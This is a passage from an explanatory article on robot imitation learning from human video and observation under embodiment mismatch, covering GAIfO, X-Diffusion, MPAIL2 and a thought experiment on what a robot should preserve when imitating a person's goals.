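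*Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch*, from October 2026, builds this kind of weighting into GAIfO itself. It uses the movements a robot has already made to estimate which human movements the robot could make, and gradually reduces the influence of the others. Early in training, only demonstrated steps close to the robot's experience count as feasible, so a step the robot hasn't tried looks much like one it can't make, just as a room the woman avoided looked like one she couldn't enter. But the estimate improves as the robot tries more movements.

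### Robots that learn from human video

Since 2025, much of the work on this problem has been about robots that learn from recordings of people. Latent action models can supply substitutes for the actions missing from video, but the robot still has to be able to carry them out, and human hands can do things that a two-fingered gripper can't.

One approach is to filter the human data. *X-Diffusion* (2025) found that training on all the human data together with robot data helped little or not at all, and sometimes made the robot worse. In tasks with plates and pans, some people gripped objects from the side, and the robot tried to do the same even though its arm couldn't.

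*X-Diffusion* uses a classifier to estimate whether a movement came from a robot or a human. The robot's policy learns by removing noise added to recorded movements, and it trains on a noisy human movement only if the classifier can't distinguish it from noisy robot movements. An accurate classifier leaves the learner without guidance in GAIfO, but here it helps by identifying the human movements that the robot shouldn't copy. The classifier would also reject human movements that the robot could make but that are unlike anything in the robot data.

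*Imitating What Works* (2026) tests feasibility more directly. It extracts the object's path from each video, has a simulated robot try to move the object along that path, and drops the paths that fail. A path may fail because the robot can't follow it or because the software misjudged where the object was. The test doesn't distinguish these causes, which is fine for training a robot but means a rejected path doesn't prove a physical limit. The method also tests each grasp together with a path, since a grip that works for lifting a jug may be useless for pouring from it.

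*Object-centric 3D Motion Field for Robot Learning from Human Videos* (2025) proposes that the robot learn how the object moves and grip it using a separate skill the robot already has. The paper argues that translating a person's hand movements into robot movements, called retargeting, is difficult and unnecessary. If the robot has fewer fingers, some hand movements have no equivalent, and existing methods often require people to use their hands like grippers while being filmed.

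*Human2Any* (2026) also learns from the movements of objects relative to one another, then plans movements within the robot's limits. Its tests included a tabletop arm and a mobile humanoid, and it needed no training data from real robots. *Tokens of Motion* (2026) breaks human skills into short primitive motions instead of having the robot copy a whole trajectory. It argues that a full trajectory mixes the skill with the details of one body, which makes the skill harder to learn and reuse.

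### Learning a reward and a plan on a real robot

Most of the earlier imitation methods needed far more practice than a real robot can get. Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026), in *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, reduced this to less than an hour. Their method, MPAIL2, starts with no trained networks and no simulator. The robot receives recordings of the task without actions or rewards, and learns three main things as it practices:

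- A world model compresses camera images into a short description and predicts how the robot's actions will change it.
- A reward network learns to give higher values to the demonstrated steps than to the steps the robot has made so far.
- A planner imagines many sequences of actions with the world model and favors those with the highest predicted reward.

A further network estimates the rewards beyond the planner's horizon, and a policy suggests plans for it to start from.

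In the pick-and-place task, MPAIL2 reached an average success rate of 82% after less than 40 minutes of training. Behavior cloning, which copies recorded actions, reached 12%, and a reinforcement learning method with both actions and rewards reached 0%. Without the planner, MPAIL2 reached 16%. At first the robot continued the demonstrated movement even after missing the object, but after about ten minutes it learned to retry the grasp.

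These results are averages over three training runs, with 50 trials per task, using the saved version from each run that turned out to have the highest success rate. The last version from each run averaged 68%, which may be closer to what a user without success labels would get.

The reward network can fail in the opposite way from GAIfO's classifier. When Han and colleagues let the reward and value training also shape the compressed description, the description collapsed in four of five runs, and the network couldn't distinguish the demonstrations from the robot's own behavior. A learned reward has to distinguish them, but if it separates every attempt from the demonstrations equally well, the robot can't use it to learn which attempts were better.

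MPAIL2 also learned to push a block from the images of one fixed camera, with a success rate of 63%. But Han and colleagues point out that even these videos showed the robot itself, operated by a person. The experiments are strong evidence that a robot can learn a reward and a plan without recorded actions, but they don't test whether it could do so after watching someone with a different body.

### What counts as doing the same thing?

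These methods make different assumptions about what the learner should preserve. Suppose a woman carries parcels from a gate to her porch, stepping over a low wall. On rainy days, she leaves them in a box by the gate. A robot with wheels and an arm can't cross the wall, but it could reach the porch by a long route around the garden.

| What the robot tries to preserve | Work that uses something like this | What the robot tends to do |
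|---|---|---|
| Her steps | GAIfO | Follows her to the wall, and gets no reward that points along the drive |
| The places where she spends her time | Liu, Ling and colleagues; Gangwani and Peng | Takes the drive only if being beyond the wall makes up for the time spent off her path |
| Her next position, as nearly as possible | The advisor of Gangwani and colleagues | Stops against the wall |
| The trips it can follow | Cao, Hao and colleagues | Leaves every parcel in the box |
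| The movement of the parcel | *Object-centric 3D Motion Field for Robot Learning from Human Videos* | Lifts the parcel over the wall and sets it down as far away as its arm can reach |
| The parcel's final place | A planner that receives only the end result | Takes the drive to the porch |

The table simplifies the methods. For example, the learner that imitates the advisor also trains to reach the recorded positions beyond the wall, so it might discover the drive by exploring.

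The last row looks the most sensible, but only because we assume that she steps over the wall to save time. She may be avoiding the drive because a neighbor's baby sleeps beside it. In that case, a robot that rattles along the drive would deliver the parcels but defeat one of her purposes. Her recorded positions would be the same either way. Choosing what the robot should preserve therefore requires an assumption about her goals, even if the method has no explicit reward.

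### Good imitation is not a recovered reward

Some imitation methods don't try to recover the demonstrator's reward, including, as Gangwani and Peng note, the widely used method that GAIfO is based on. GAIfO's classifier produces a number called a reward, but as in other adversarial methods, that number depends on the learner's current behavior. A step can earn 1.10 while the learner takes it less often than the demonstrator, then 0.69 once the learner takes it equally often. When imitation is perfect, every step earns 0.69, so the final reward can't be used to tell better steps from worse ones.

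Imitating the learner's own attempts has a different problem, because Gangwani and Peng explain that their method recovers a reward for the stored attempts, not for the demonstrator. If a robot with two damaged legs limps in its best attempts, a reward fitted to those attempts may favor limping. If the legs were then repaired and the robot retrained with that reward, it might still limp.

In the simulated tests, the researchers already knew the task's true reward and used it to train the demonstrators and score the learners. A high score therefore means that a learner performed the task well, but nobody checked whether it had inferred why the demonstrator moved as it did. The demonstrators also had plenty of practice in their own environments, so none of these tests involved a demonstrator with a seriously mistaken belief about the world.

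In the previous section, a mistake about the wind led to a large error in the duck's inferred preference. A learner could make the same mistake without inferring a preference. Suppose a motorboat that the wind hardly moves learns to imitate the duck's landings, and goes to bank A on 90% of mornings and bank B on 10%. No classifier could tell its landings from the duck's. But if the wind alone would have taken the duck to A 999 times in 1,000, the duck was struggling to reach B, while the boat steers itself to A on nine mornings in ten.
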